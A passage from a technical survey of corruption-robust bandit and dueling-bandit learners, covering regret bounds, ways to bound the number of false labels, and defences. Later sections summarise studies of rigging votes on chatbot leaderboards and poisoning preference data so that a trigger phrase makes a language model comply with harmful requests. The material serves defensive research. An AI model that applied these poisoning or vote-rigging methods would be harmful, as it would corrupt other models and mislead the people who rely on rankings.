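If the adversary corrupts C_m of the N_m rounds in an epoch, it can shift an option's average by only about 2C_m/N_m, apart from chance, for the reason given in the 1% example. The learner tries an option at most about 4N_m times in the next epoch, so an error of this size adds regret of order C_m per option. After that, the influence of the old corruption on the estimates falls eightfold with each epoch, while the maximum number of tries grows only fourfold. The added regret therefore at least halves each epoch, and its sum stays of order C_m. Over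 all epochs and K options, corruption adds regret of order KC to the clean regret of about (log T)/Δ per option.

Di and colleagues describe the corruption term in this result as linear in C, while Agarwal and colleagues write it as KC. The original theorem has KC, and an appendix gives an example in which BARBAR loses about that much. One option pays 1 and the rest pay nothing. The adversary zeroes the good option's payoff for an epoch of about C rounds, after which all the options look equally good. BARBAR then plans about C tries of each option, so the next epoch is about K times as long, and trying the K − 1 bad options adds regret of about (K − 1)C.

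BARBAR's constants are large. For 100 options, a million rounds and 95% confidence, λ is about 13,000. BARBAR tries every option about λ times in its first epoch, which would take 1.3 million rounds, more than the whole run.

Gupta and colleagues also show that a learner that knows C can reduce the KC term to order C. Not knowing C therefore still seemed to increase this term by a factor of K, and they left open whether a learner could avoid the increase.

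### Epochs that the adversary can't stretch

In the example above, the damage comes from an epoch that the adversary lengthened. Hu and Chen (2025), in *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits*, fix the length of every epoch in advance. Their learner, BARBAT, plans its tries much as BARBAR does and gives all the leftover rounds to the option with the best average in the previous epoch. Each epoch is at most 14/3 times as long as the one before. An adversary that spoils a whole epoch of C rounds can therefore cause regret of at most about 4.7C in the next one, however many options there are.

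Giving so many rounds to one option is expensive if it is the wrong one, so BARBAT also demands more certainty in later epochs. Its expected regret is of order

C + Σ log T · log(KT)/Δᵢ + K log(1/Δ) · log(K/Δ)/Δ

where the sum runs over the worse options, Δᵢ is the gap of option i, and Δ is the smallest of these gaps. The corruption term matches the lower limit without any knowledge of C.

As Hu and Chen note, a 2021 algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin also has a corruption term of order C, and its clean regret is lower by a logarithmic factor. But it solves an optimization problem in every round, whereas BARBAT's probabilities stay the same throughout an epoch, so a company could draw many choices at once and send them to different servers. If V learners share their data, each one's regret falls by a factor of V, and they need to exchange only about V log T messages. Another version updates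 only M times during the run, which multiplies the corruption term by T^(1/(M+3)). With a million rounds and 17 updates, the corruption term doubles, but the clean term grows by a factor of about 16.

A simpler method by Liu, Wang and Fang adjusts the choice probabilities directly and has regret of order K(log T)/Δ + C/Δ. When the gap Δ is 0.1, the corruption term is ten times C, although their C measures changes in expected payoff and may be smaller for the same tampering.

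### Duels without features

In a duel, the learner can waste a comparison in a way that has no counterpart in an ordinary bandit. Without features or an assumed ranking, a comparison between two mediocre films provides no information about the best one. Agarwal and colleagues assume only that there is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. Their algorithm, WIWR (winner isolation with recourse), keeps one option as an "anchor", its current guess at the winner:

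1. It draws a challenger at random, with higher probability for options that looked close to the best in the previous epoch.
2. It compares the challenger with the anchor.
3. If the challenger has won more than half of all their comparisons so far, it becomes the new anchor.
4. At the end of the epoch, WIWR estimates each option's gap again from its results as a challenger in that epoch.

The adversary can work out the anchor in advance but not the challenger. While the anchor is the wrong option, even honest answers distort the estimated gaps, so the proof counts these rounds as further corruption. There can be about KC/Δ such rounds, where Δ is now the smallest amount by which the winner's probability of beating another option exceeds one half. Each round can add constant regret for every option, so the corruption term is of order K²C/Δ.

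This bound is very large. If there are 100 films and the best beats each of the others 60% of the time, then Δ is 0.1 and a single flip adds about 100,000 to the bound, ignoring constants and logarithms. Under Agarwal and colleagues' measure of regret, a learner can lose at most 200,000 in a million rounds of this problem. Even with no flips, another term in the bound is about 100 million.

Saha and Gaillard reduced the corruption term to 2C. They run two ordinary bandit algorithms, one for each side of the duel. Each draws an option at random and receives a loss of 1 if its option loses the comparison and 0 if it wins. The two losses always add to 1, so the expected regret of the duels is the average of the two algorithms' expected regrets.

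Each algorithm's payoffs depend on its opponent, which changes as it learns, so an algorithm for fixed payoffs would have no guarantee here. Saha and Gaillard use Zimmert and Seldin's algorithm, which works both when payoffs are random with fixed averages and when an adversary chooses them. Its guarantee for adversarial payoffs covers the changing opponent and the flipped labels together.

For the 100 films, with a million rounds and C = 1,000, their bound is about 69,000, of which the flips account for 2,000. Regret here is the average of the two gaps, so the learner could lose at most 100,000. The same proof gives a second bound that doesn't depend on the gaps. The expected regret measured on the falsified results is at most 4√(KT) + 1 whatever the adversary does, and the true regret is at most C higher. This second bound is about 41,000, including constants.

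Their C counts every reversal in the prepared table that involves the best film. In the earlier example of tampering in 1,000 rounds, that count was 59,400. But the proof uses only the best film's results against the two films that the algorithms draw, so each round contributes at most 1, and a count of 1,000 would be enough.

The guarantee concerns average regret, and single runs can be worse. Saha and Gaillard cite a result by Auer and Chiang that no learner can have optimal high-probability bounds for both random and adversarial payoffs, though the shortfall is only logarithmic. The algorithm also needs a weak adversary because it gives extra weight to rare observations.

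In the paper's experiments with ten options, the method had lower regret than four other dueling algorithms when 20% or 40% of the labels were false. The false labels were random flips, which shrink every lead without changing the order of the options. At 40%, a lead of 0.1 shrinks to 0.02. The 2C term is then far above the largest possible regret, so the experiment gives some evidence of robustness that the theorem doesn't cover, but only against random errors. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies the case where the learner compares more than two options at once.

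### Letting the guesses compete

None of these dueling methods uses features, so they would have to learn about every film separately. A more general approach is to run several copies of a learner that needs a bound on C, each with a different guess for that bound. Wei and colleagues do this with COBE, which they developed mainly for reinforcement learning but which also covers linear contextual bandits.

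COBE's guesses start at about √T and double from there, because a guess below √T can't improve a regret rate that already contains √T. For a million rounds, the guesses are 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on, up to about a million. COBE draws the copy with the lowest guess in about half the rounds, the next in a quarter, then an eighth, and so on.

As with the layered learner, each copy is exposed to only its share of the corruption. COBE draws the copy with guess 16,384 in one round out of 32, so if that guess is right, at most about 512 of the copy's rounds should be corrupted. The same calculation gives 512 for every other copy, so COBE can set them all to the same tolerance, about 1,000 including a margin for chance.

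COBE uses the copies' payoffs to find guesses that are too low. It divides each copy's total payoff by the share of rounds in which that copy was in charge, so that the totals are comparable, and then checks every pair of copies. Suppose the copy with the lower guess has a smaller total than the other, and the gap is larger than chance, corruption and that copy's own regret guarantee can explain. Then the lowest guess in the list must be too low, so COBE drops it and starts again with the rest. With high probability, COBE never drops a guess that is at least C.

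The check tests for lost payoff and doesn't measure corruption, so a guess can be far too low and still be kept if its copy earns as much as it should. There is no reason to drop a guess in that case.

If the base learner has regret of order √T + C when given C, COBE has the same regret without being given C, up to logarithms and factors that don't depend on T or C. For linear contextual bandits, Wei and colleagues could reach this rate only with a base learner that is too slow to run in practice. Their efficient version has a corruption term of up to √(CT). A later learner by He and colleagues, which weights observations by uncertainty, is efficient and has an additive bound for known C, so it should make a better base learner.

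### What happens if the adversary sees the draw

COBE assumes an adversary that acts only on what happened in earlier rounds. A strong adversary also sees the current choice, which often reveals which copy made it. It can then corrupt only the rounds in which the copy with guess 16,384 makes the choice. About 1,000 corrupted rounds are enough to exceed that copy's tolerance, even though its guess is sixteen times as high.

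The check also fails, because COBE multiplies this copy's payoffs by 32 to make up for how rarely it is selected, so 1,000 units of payoff removed by the adversary count as 32,000. The copy that should have exposed the low guesses then looks worse than they do. A better check can't help, because the impossibility theorem for strong adversaries applies to every learner with low clean regret. MS-SE-WR, the method from Wang, Zuo and colleagues that runs copies at several tolerance levels against a strong adversary, gives each copy its full tolerance level and has much weaker bounds.

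It is easy to get the order of play wrong when applying a method to a new setting. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) applies COBE's approach to ranked lists, where a user reads from the top and clicks the first attractive item. The paper states a regret of order KC + K(log T)/Δ for unknown C, but in its protocol the adversary acts after seeing the list. A list with one item is an ordinary bandit, and no learner can have a bound of this form against a strong adversary with an unknown budget. The result is therefore safe to use only if the adversary acts before the learner draws a copy.

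Ghaffari and colleagues' experiments on data from Yelp, MovieLens and LastFM still indicate how quickly the methods learn. In one representative set of 40,000 rounds, their method had 98% less regret than a version of BARBAR adapted to ranked lists, even though that version has the better corruption term when the list is short. They attribute this largely to BARBAR's long epochs, which delay every update.

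### Sharing the data between guesses

Copies that learn separately waste data. The copy with guess 16,384 learns from only one round in 32, which may be too few if there are many features. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called Shared-Grid, in which all the guesses share the same data and estimates. They differ only in the size of the confidence radius around those estimates. Each guess yields a recommended action, and a master algorithm chooses which one to follow.

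The learner has limited resources, such as an advertiser's fixed budget, and only a few of the many features matter. False reports can do extra damage here because an expensive advertisement that looks cheap uses up the budget unnoticed. The adversary is weak, and C is the sum over rounds of the largest change in each round, with payoffs and resource use measured in the same units.

When the learner has a valid bound Γ on C, its regret is of order √T + Γ if its own choices produce varied enough data. If it must explore at random to get that variety, its regret is of order T^(2/3) + ΓT^(1/3). For T = 1,000,000 rounds and Γ = 1,000, these regrets are 2,000 and 110,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

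Without a bound on the number of corrupted labels, the clean terms √T and T^(2/3) stay the same, but Shared-Grid also incurs regret from an initial phase and from comparing the guesses, even when no labels are corrupted. The √T version also assumes that the learner plays the recommended actions often enough to learn about them. Wang, Li and colleagues state this as a condition that the run must satisfy, and varied situations alone don't ensure it.

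### The missing case of contextual duels

Neither COBE nor Shared-Grid seems to have a published version for contextual duels, which the film service would need. COBE's check compares the copies' rewards, but a preference label doesn't reveal how good either film is. Labels would split about 50–50 both for a copy that shows the two best films and for one that shows the two worst.

One way around this would be to let one copy pick the first film and another copy pick the second. The label would then be evidence about which copy chooses better. Saha and Gaillard do something similar with their two algorithms, though not to test guesses about C. But RCDB, the learner for contextual duels, chooses both films together, and its proof depends on this, so splitting the pair between copies would require a new proof. A shared set of estimates wouldn't fit RCDB directly either, because its tolerance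 level determines how much weight each label gets, which changes the estimates.

If someone solved these problems, the service could stop guessing C for tampering that doesn't depend on the pair shown, such as votes from a script that ignores the pair. It would still need a tolerance level for viewers and scripts that look at the pair before voting.

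## Finding outside evidence for a bound on the count

A strong adversary can make false answers look like honest disagreement, so the film service can't get a safe limit on C from the labels alone. It needs evidence that the adversary doesn't control, such as a limit on how many accounts the adversary can open or a second record of what viewers chose.

### Limiting accounts

If each account can answer at most m questions and at most h accounts are hostile, C is at most mh. With a cap of 20 answers and 500 hostile accounts, C is at most 10,000. Collecting a million answers under that cap requires at least 50,000 accounts, so the 500 hostile ones are at most 1% of all accounts. The bound holds however the hostile viewers choose when to lie, and it doesn't require anyone to identify them.

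The difficulty is finding h. One approach is to ask how many accounts an attacker could afford. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimate the cost of an attack on Chatbot Arena, where an "action" is a vote or just a look at a comparison:

cost = accounts needed × price per account + actions × cost per action + preparation

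The number of accounts needed is the number of actions divided by the cap, rounded up. Preparation means building a classifier that recognises which AI model wrote an answer, because the site hides the names until after the vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that this costs $440. If an account costs $1 and the cap is 20, an attacker with $10,000 can afford about 190,000 actions. Huang and colleagues estimate that also rejecting previously used prompts would add about $2.20 per action, which would reduce the number to about 4,200.

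This limit depends on a guess about the attacker's budget. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that a rich attacker could hire many real people, and a film's fans might do the work for free. A cap also doesn't stop someone from altering honest accounts' answers after they arrive.

It helps to cap the comparisons an account can see as well as its votes. In their simulations, moving a model from fifth place to fourth took 322 votes but 18,000 comparisons, because the model rarely came up. With a cap of 20 votes the attacker needs 17 accounts, but with a cap of 20 comparisons it needs 900. The advantage shrinks if the attacker also votes against the model's rivals. In *InterPol* (2026), moving a model from fifth place to first took 45,800 comparisons without these extra votes and 22,200 with them. The film service would get even less protection, because it shows the films it ranks highest more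 and more often as it learns.

### Questions with known answers

The service could secretly mix in questions whose answers it already knows and count the wrong answers it gets back. This assumes that the adversary can't recognise these questions and lies on them as often as on the others.

This is hard with preferences because few such questions have a right answer. If values lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap is 2, and even at that gap 12% of honest viewers choose the worse film. Without an adversary, a thousand questions about such a pair would produce about 119 wrong answers, give or take 10. If an adversary reversed another ten, or 1% of the labels, the change would be hard to distinguish from chance. These questions also add regret, up to 2 each, because the service has to show a film known to be bad.

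Questions with a factual answer, such as "choose the film on the left", don't depend on taste. They catch careless viewers and simple scripts, but a person who lies only about one particular film will pass them all.

### Repeated labels

Asking several people about the same pair shows how much they disagree but not why, and even honest experts often disagree. Collecting more answers from the same pool of people doesn't help if the adversary can falsify those too.

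Repeated labels are more useful if some come from people the service trusts. If the public prefers film A to film B in 40% of comparisons, while a trusted panel prefers it in 60%, at least a fifth of the public's labels on this pair may be false. But an estimate from 1,000 panel answers has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the panel could easily miss an attack that flips 1% of the labels on that pair. The panel also has to label the pairs that the adversary targets.

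The two groups may also just have different tastes. Huang, Nasr and colleagues cite earlier research in which paid crowd workers rated generated text very differently from schoolteachers. A gap between panel and public is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure how many labels were flipped.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit can give an upper limit on the number of corrupted labels if the service can reliably check individual labels. Suppose someone may be altering stored answers, but each viewer's device keeps a receipt that the adversary can't change. The service draws 1,000 of its million labels at random and finds that five differ from their receipts.

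The best estimate of the flipped share is 0.5%, or 5,000 labels, but the sample may have contained unusually few flips by chance. The 95% upper confidence limit is the share at which a sample of 1,000 would contain five or fewer flips only 5% of the time. That share is about 1.05%, so the service can take C to be at most 10,500. With the tolerance level set to 10,500, the leading terms of the regret bound are 10,000 + 105,000 = 115,000. If the regret guarantee holds with 95% probability, then the guarantee and the limit on C both hold with probability at least 90%.

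Checking 10,000 labels and finding 50 flips would lower the limit to about 6,300. Checking 1,000 and finding none would still leave a limit of about 3,000, three times the default tolerance of √T.

The receipts show only what viewers clicked, so this audit misses viewers who lied. Asking them again wouldn't reliably identify the liars, because honest people often change their minds. At the rate in the small study described earlier, asking again would produce about 320 mismatches in 1,000 honest labels. A service that faces both hostile accounts and altered records has to add the two limits. If those are 10,000 and 10,500, C̄ would be 20,500.

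The calculation also assumes that a flipped label is as likely to enter the sample as any other. An adversary that can recognise audited items breaks this assumption by not flipping them. Suppose it flips 50,000 of the million labels. A random sample of 1,000 should contain about 50 flips, but if the adversary avoids the sample, the audit finds none and gives an upper limit of 3,000. If the adversary recognises 90% of the audited items, the share of flips found is only a tenth of the true share. Five flips in the sample would then be consistent with as many as 105,000 overall, and the auditor could not tell from the results that the adversary had avoided audited items.

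The service can prevent this by drawing the sample after the labels are stored where the adversary can't reach them. But RCDB's tolerance level must be set before the first round. An audit of last year's labels supports this year's level only if the attack doesn't get worse, and an adversary that knows about the audit can wait until it is over. An audit at the end of the run can still check whether the chosen level was high enough.

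### A count or a share

The audit measures the share of labels that are corrupted, but the learner needs a count. Converting one into the other is easy for a run of fixed length, but the difference becomes important as the run gets longer.

If a fixed share ε of the labels is corrupted, C = εT, and even a learner that knows ε has regret of order d√T + dεT. For the film service, with 1% of a million labels flipped, this is 110,000, and average regret per round stays above 0.1 however large T is. No algorithm can avoid extra regret of order dC in the worst case.

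Di and colleagues describe their setting as one in which only a minority of the feedback is adversarial. With the default tolerance level, that minority has to be very small:

| Rounds T | Default level √T | Share of labels | Clean checks needed to support it | Average regret if 1% are flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 300 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 3,000 | 0.11 |
| 100,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 0.101 |

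The fourth column gives the number of labels an audit would have to check, without finding any flips, to support the default level with 95% confidence. The last column assumes the learner knows the share and sets its level accordingly, and it ignores constants, logarithms and κ.

Whether C behaves like a fixed count or a fixed share of the labels depends on who is attacking. A fixed group of accounts with a lifetime cap on answers can falsify only a fixed number of them. With a daily cap, that number grows with each day of the run. If hostile viewers join at the same rate as honest ones, the corrupted share stays constant.

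### Hostile votes on chatbot comparison sites

Researchers have measured how many false votes would change the rankings on sites where people compare AI models. The smallest numbers come from Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. They changed the top model in a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models by reversing three well-chosen votes. In MT-Bench, which had 3,355 votes, it took 46 reversals. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, deleted votes instead. Deleting 0.003% of the Chatbot Arena votes changed the top model, but MT-Bench was again harder to change, which they think is due to its expert annotators and carefully constructed prompts.

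The three flips are less alarming than they sound because both teams chose the votes after seeing the whole record. Even a strong adversary can't do that, because it has to decide on each label before it sees the later ones. Thirty random changes barely moved the ranking. If three votes decide which of two models leads, the data hardly separate them, so choosing the wrong one probably adds little regret. Oyarhoseini and colleagues needed about 13 times as many changes on average when they required two models to swap places by more than their margins of error.

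Adding new votes to a large record takes more effort. Huang, Nasr and colleagues replayed about 1.7 million Chatbot Arena votes and found that moving a top-five model by one place took between 163 and 3,125 hostile votes. In a similar simulation, *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* raised models by about ten places with 20,000 rigged votes. Adding 100,000 honest votes at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place.

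*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used about 100,000 votes. Fewer than 2,000 manipulated votes were enough to raise a model two or three places, and 10,000 raised some models by as many as 20. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the total number of votes, so the share of hostile votes is what matters on these leaderboards.

Bandit theory predicts that a learner with low regret is easier to attack than a ranking site, because an adversary can defeat it with on the order of √T flips. The difference probably comes from how the two choose comparisons. A ranking site keeps showing every model, so the attacker has to keep up with a steady supply of honest votes about the target. A learner with low regret soon stops comparing options that look bad, so the attacker only has to outweigh a few honest answers.

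These experiments show how many false votes an attacker would need, but not how many false votes people actually cast. Huang, Nasr and colleagues report that, as of early 2025, Chatbot Arena's operators knew of no attempt to manipulate its ranking. The film service therefore can't take a value for C from these experiments.

Some manipulation involves no false votes. Fleisig and colleagues also simulated users who vote honestly but choose prompts that suit one model, for instance by writing in a language it handles well. This raised models by up to 15 places with C = 0. A contextual learner should be less vulnerable if its features include the language, because it estimates each option's value in each context instead of one overall score.

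The defences on these sites mostly make attacks more expensive. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and rate limits, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs when Huang, Nasr and colleagues wrote. Fleisig and colleagues recommend stopping users from viewing many comparisons without voting. Statistical filters are less reliable:

- Suspending users who repeatedly gave the same response removed 80% of the gain from the simplest attack in the vote-rigging study, but attackers can vary their responses.
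- Discarding votes for models that should lose at least 70% of the time reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven. It also discards the honest minority.
- Testing whether an account's votes fit the usual pattern catches clumsy attackers, but not those who copy the public ranking when they vote on other models.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues suggest publishing a slightly falsified ranking so that the site can detect anyone who copies it. This works because the site then has information that the attacker lacks, whereas the proof that labels can't reveal C assumes an adversary that knows how honest people would vote. Adding more noise makes detection easier but makes the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

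### Poisoned preference data

Companies also use preference labels to train language models. In direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns directly from pairs of responses, with one marked as better. Other methods first train a reward model, which scores responses, and then train the language model to score well. In most experiments, the attacker wants the model to behave badly only when a prompt contains a certain phrase, called a trigger.

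The share of false pairs an attacker needs varies widely. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) reversed the labels on pairs that contained a trigger. Reversing 2% of the pairs made a small model trained with DPO comply with every harmful test request that contained the trigger. When they used the same kind of data to train a reward model instead, reversing 5% had no meaningful effect. With DPO, reversing 1% was enough if an attacker had also poisoned 0.5% of the safety examples in the previous training stage. A limit that looks safe for one data set may therefore be too high when another is corrupted as well.

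In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) altered 3% of the pairs to make 22 models mention a chosen name. The trigger raised the frequency of mentions by anywhere from less than one percentage point to more than 80, depending on the model. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), even 10% poisoned pairs produced the unwanted behaviour on only 30% of new prompts for one model and 7% for another. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) also poisoned 10% of the examples (200 of 2,000), but their model then chose a false statement in 97% of multiple-choice tests. They found that ordinary users could cause lasting changes using only up or down votes over a few hundred interactions.

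Theory gives some idea of when the number of flips has to grow with the data. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study a simplified form of DPO in which an attacker wants to produce one particular model. Let G be the strength with which the honest comparisons pull training away from that model. One flip can cancel at most a fixed amount g of this pull, so the attacker needs at least G/g flips. G usually grows with the amount of honest data, and the number of flips needed grows with it. Yang and colleagues also derive conditions under which no choice of K flips can succeed. They report that Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied attackers who add new pairs and found that the number of pairs needed grows linearly with the size of the original data set.

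Yet *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the larger ones trained on far more clean text. The documents were pretraining data, not preference labels. One likely reason for the difference is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to counteract the attack.

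The film service would face a similar problem if an adversary lied about a kind of film that honest viewers had rarely compared. RCDB rightly gives such answers little weight, but it relies on ten known features, and no such list exists for a language model. Regret would also be a poor measure of a hidden trigger because it adds up losses over all rounds, so a model that behaves dangerously in one conversation in 100,000 could still have very low regret.

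## Testing whether a learner is as robust as its theorem says

Once the film service has chosen a tolerance level, it has to run simulations to estimate how much regret to expect, because the theorems' bounds are too loose to predict it. Researchers have tested several preference learners this way, but they nearly always gave the learner the true number of flips, C, so most of their results apply only when C is known.

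### RCDB with the true count

Di and colleagues tested RCDB on 32 options with five features each. The same options are available in every round, so although RCDB can handle changing situations, this test doesn't include any. Simulated people answer according to the sigmoid for 2,000 rounds, and the adversary flips 45 answers, which is √T rounded up. The paper compares four attacks, each of which stops when the budget runs out:

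- The greedy attack flips the first 45 answers.
- The random attack flips each answer with a fixed probability.
- The "adversarial" attack flips an answer only if it favours the better option, so the early answers are all wrong.
- The misleading attack picks an inferior option and makes it win every comparison.

RCDB had lower average regret over ten runs than Saha's MaxInP, the learner by Bengs and colleagues, and MaxPairUCB. MaxPairUCB is the most informative comparison because it picks pairs by the same rule as RCDB but gives every answer full weight. The learner by Bengs and colleagues was the strongest rival under the greedy and random attacks, but the misleading attack harmed its performance most.

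Di and colleagues set RCDB's parameters using the true number of flips, C, and kept them the same for all four attacks. They tuned the other algorithms separately for each attack, which gave those algorithms an advantage they wouldn't have in practice, where the attack isn't known in advance. But only RCDB had a setting based on C.

In a second test, they raised C from 20 to 200 under the greedy attack. RCDB's regret grew roughly in proportion to C, which they take as support for the dC term in their theorem. However, they also raised the number of flips RCDB was set to allow for, so the extra regret could come from RCDB giving answers less weight as well as from the attack. With the settings in the theorem, RCDB needs roughly 2C²/d comparisons along one direction before it gives new answers there full weight. That is 160 comparisons for C = 20 and 16,000 for C = 200, eight times the length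 of the run. With weights this low, RCDB would probably have high regret even if nobody flipped a label. To separate the two causes, they would have needed a run with the parameters set for 200 flips and no attack.

The run is also too short for the theorem to give a meaningful bound on regret. Values lie between −2 and 2, so κ is about 0.018 and regret can't exceed 16,000, but the two leading terms of the bound, d√T/κ and dC/κ, already add up to about 25,000. RCDB's good results are therefore evidence that it works in cases where the theorem gives no useful guarantee.

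### One weight for false and late answers

Oh (2026), in *Robust Linear Dueling Bandits with Post-serving Context*, extends this kind of weighting to answers that arrive late. While an answer is pending, the estimate lacks a contribution it should have, and this causes an error much like the error from a flip. Oh's learner, RCDP-UCB, limits both errors with a single weight. It calculates this weight as RCDB does, but the threshold is now

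α = √d/(C + D)

where D measures the delay. Flips can move the estimate by at most αC and late answers by about αD, so together they move it by about √d, whatever C and D are.

D is the average delay in rounds if the delays are random, and √Λ if an adversary chooses them with a total of at most Λ. The square root appears because the limit on total delay also limits how many answers can be pending at once. If m answers are pending, the newest has waited at least one round, the next at least two, and so on, so their delays add up to at least m²/2. With Λ = 10,000, at most about 141 answers can be pending at once.

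RCDP-UCB calculates its weights from all the pairs it has shown, including those whose answers haven't arrived. It can do this because it has a record of every pair it showed. If it used only the answered pairs, the standard analysis would give a regret term proportional to C × D. For C = 25 and D = 100, C × D is 2,500, while C + D is 125. In an experiment reported in Oh's conference slides, a version that used only the answered pairs was no longer robust.

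The regret bound is of order d(√T + C + D), ignoring κ. A further term covers features that the learner has to predict because it sees them only after choosing, such as how long a meal took to arrive. For the film service, 1,000 flips and a D of 1,000 would each add 10,000 to the leading rate.

The slides describe C, Λ and the average delay as quantities for the analysis, not as inputs to the algorithm. But the formula for α contains C + D, and Oh set α in the tests using the true value of that sum, 125. The algorithm doesn't take the kind of delay as an input, but it does need C + D, and D depends on the kind of delay. Suppose answers arrive 100 rounds late on average over a million rounds. If the delays are random, D is 100. If an adversary can distribute the same total delay freely, D is 10,000. The tests don't show this difference because they use an average delay of 100 or a total delay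 of 10,000, and D is 100 in both cases.

The tests used ten options, ten features known in advance, 25 flipped labels and 2,000 rounds, and the results were averaged over ten runs. RCDP-UCB had lower regret than RCDB and the three competing algorithms from Di and colleagues' tests under both kinds of delay. RCDB's higher regret is mostly due to the delays, because it doesn't account for late answers.

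In another test with random delays, Oh varied the number of flips between 10 and 20, and RCDP-UCB again did best. Since D is 100, C + D rises only from 110 to 120, so α hardly changes. The test is therefore close to one with a fixed tolerance level, but the number of flips stays well below the total the learner allows for.

Another set of tests still simulates the preferences but takes the items' features from real data, including a collection of emails sorted into spam and non-spam. In each round the learner chooses from 30 random items, and an item's class determines its value. RCDP-UCB again had the lowest regret, although its assumption that values are linear in the features holds only approximately here.

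### When the worst outcomes matter most

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) applies uncertainty weights to a learner that takes a sequence of actions in each episode. A person then gives one label per episode by comparing the resulting trajectory with a fixed reference trajectory. The learner sets the weight of this comparison before the label exists, and the adversary then sees the true label and may flip it. The learner receives an upper bound C on the number of flips.

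The aim is a high average return in the worst fraction q of trajectories, known as conditional value at risk. With q = 0.2, only the worst fifth counts, and each of those trajectories has five times its usual influence on the average. Over K episodes, the regret is of order

(d/κ)√(K/q) + dC/(κq)

plus another term if the learner also has to find out how its actions lead to outcomes. Compared with an ordinary average, q = 0.2 multiplies the learning term by about 2.2 and the flip term by 5. Flips do more damage because their errors can be concentrated on the few trajectories that count.

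Ni and Lai tested the method on a small problem with nine policies and four possible outcomes, using four attacks adapted from those of Di and colleagues. With 20 flips in 6,000 episodes and a known link between actions and outcomes, the weighted learner's average regret was between 2,600 and 2,700, depending on the attack. A learner that gave every answer full weight and widened its radius for the worst case had about twice as much regret, between 5,370 and 5,500. Both learners knew the true C. When they also had to learn how actions lead to outcomes, the weighted learner's average regret was between 3,560 and 3,630, and the other learner's was between 5,940 and 6,030.

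Their other experiment is more informative about the value of knowing C. They varied the number of flips from zero to 80 and included a third learner that assumed all labels were honest, which is the same as fixing the tolerance level at zero. Without flips, all three learners behaved identically. The third learner's confidence region excluded the true parameters at some point in two of ten runs with 60 flips, and in all ten with 80. The weighted learner's region never excluded them.

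Yet Ni and Lai note that the unprotected learner can have lower regret over a run of this length, because its smaller radius makes it explore less. Protection could therefore add more regret in this problem than the flips did. But the attack flips truthful-looking answers without using the learner's current estimates, so a better attack might reverse the result. An invalid confidence region is a warning that such an attack may exist, even if regret in the experiment is low.

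### Widening the intervals for pairs

Lyu and colleagues, whose attack on the dueling learner RUCB takes only about K log T flips, also propose a defence. Their algorithm, AA-RUCB, requires an upper limit A on the number of flips. After n comparisons of a pair, it widens the interval for that pair by

cA√(log t)/(nK²)

where t is the current round and c is a setting that controls exploration. Their regret bound is of order K² log T + A√(log T), and with A = 0 the algorithm is the same as RUCB.

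The bound applies only to extremely long runs. An adversary that uses all A flips on one pair can shift that pair's observed result by A/n, and the extra width covers this shift only once c√(log t) reaches K². With ten options and c = 0.6, as in the experiments, reaching that point takes e^27,778 rounds, a number with more than 12,000 digits. The proof counts every earlier round as a possible loss. By the time the guarantee takes effect, √(log T) is at least 167, so the flip term is at least 167A.

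In one experiment, the adversary has a budget of 7,071 flips over 500,000 rounds. By the end, the extra width covers about 154 flips on each pair, or 2% of the budget. This would be nearly enough if the adversary spread its flips evenly over all 45 pairs. But Lyu and colleagues' attack uses only the nine pairs that include the target. If it spent the whole budget, it would average 786 flips per pair.

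AA-RUCB did much better in the experiments than this calculation suggests. Lyu and colleagues raised the attacker's budget from about 3,500 to 35,000 flips, and regret stayed well below the worst case. But the learner's limit and the attacker's budget are the same number A, as in Di and colleagues' second test, so the experiments don't show what happens when the limit is wrong.

### Unknown corruption and wrong limits

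*Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing a learner that doesn't know how much corruption to expect. Its learner, RoSMID, chooses from a continuous range of options and moves step by step in the direction that people seem to prefer. The corruption distorts how much better one option seems than another, rather than flipping labels directly. This distortion shrinks over time as people get to know their own preferences, and its total over T rounds is of order T^ρ.

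RoSMID can use ρ to set its step size, but Cheng and colleagues also tested it with a fixed step size and without giving it ρ. They used five features, 100,000 rounds and ρ equal to 0.5, 0.6 or 0.75, which corresponds to a total distortion of about 316, 1,000 or 5,600, ignoring constants. In all three cases, average regret per round was still falling at the end. RoSMID did best of the four algorithms, although Sparring, which has no guarantee in this setting, did nearly as well.

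They also prove a tradeoff between tolerance of distortion and clean regret. If the step size is proportional to T^(−a), with a ≥ 1/2, RoSMID's clean regret is at least of order T^a on some problems. With a = 1/2, its regret still grows more slowly than T for a total distortion of any order below T^(3/4).

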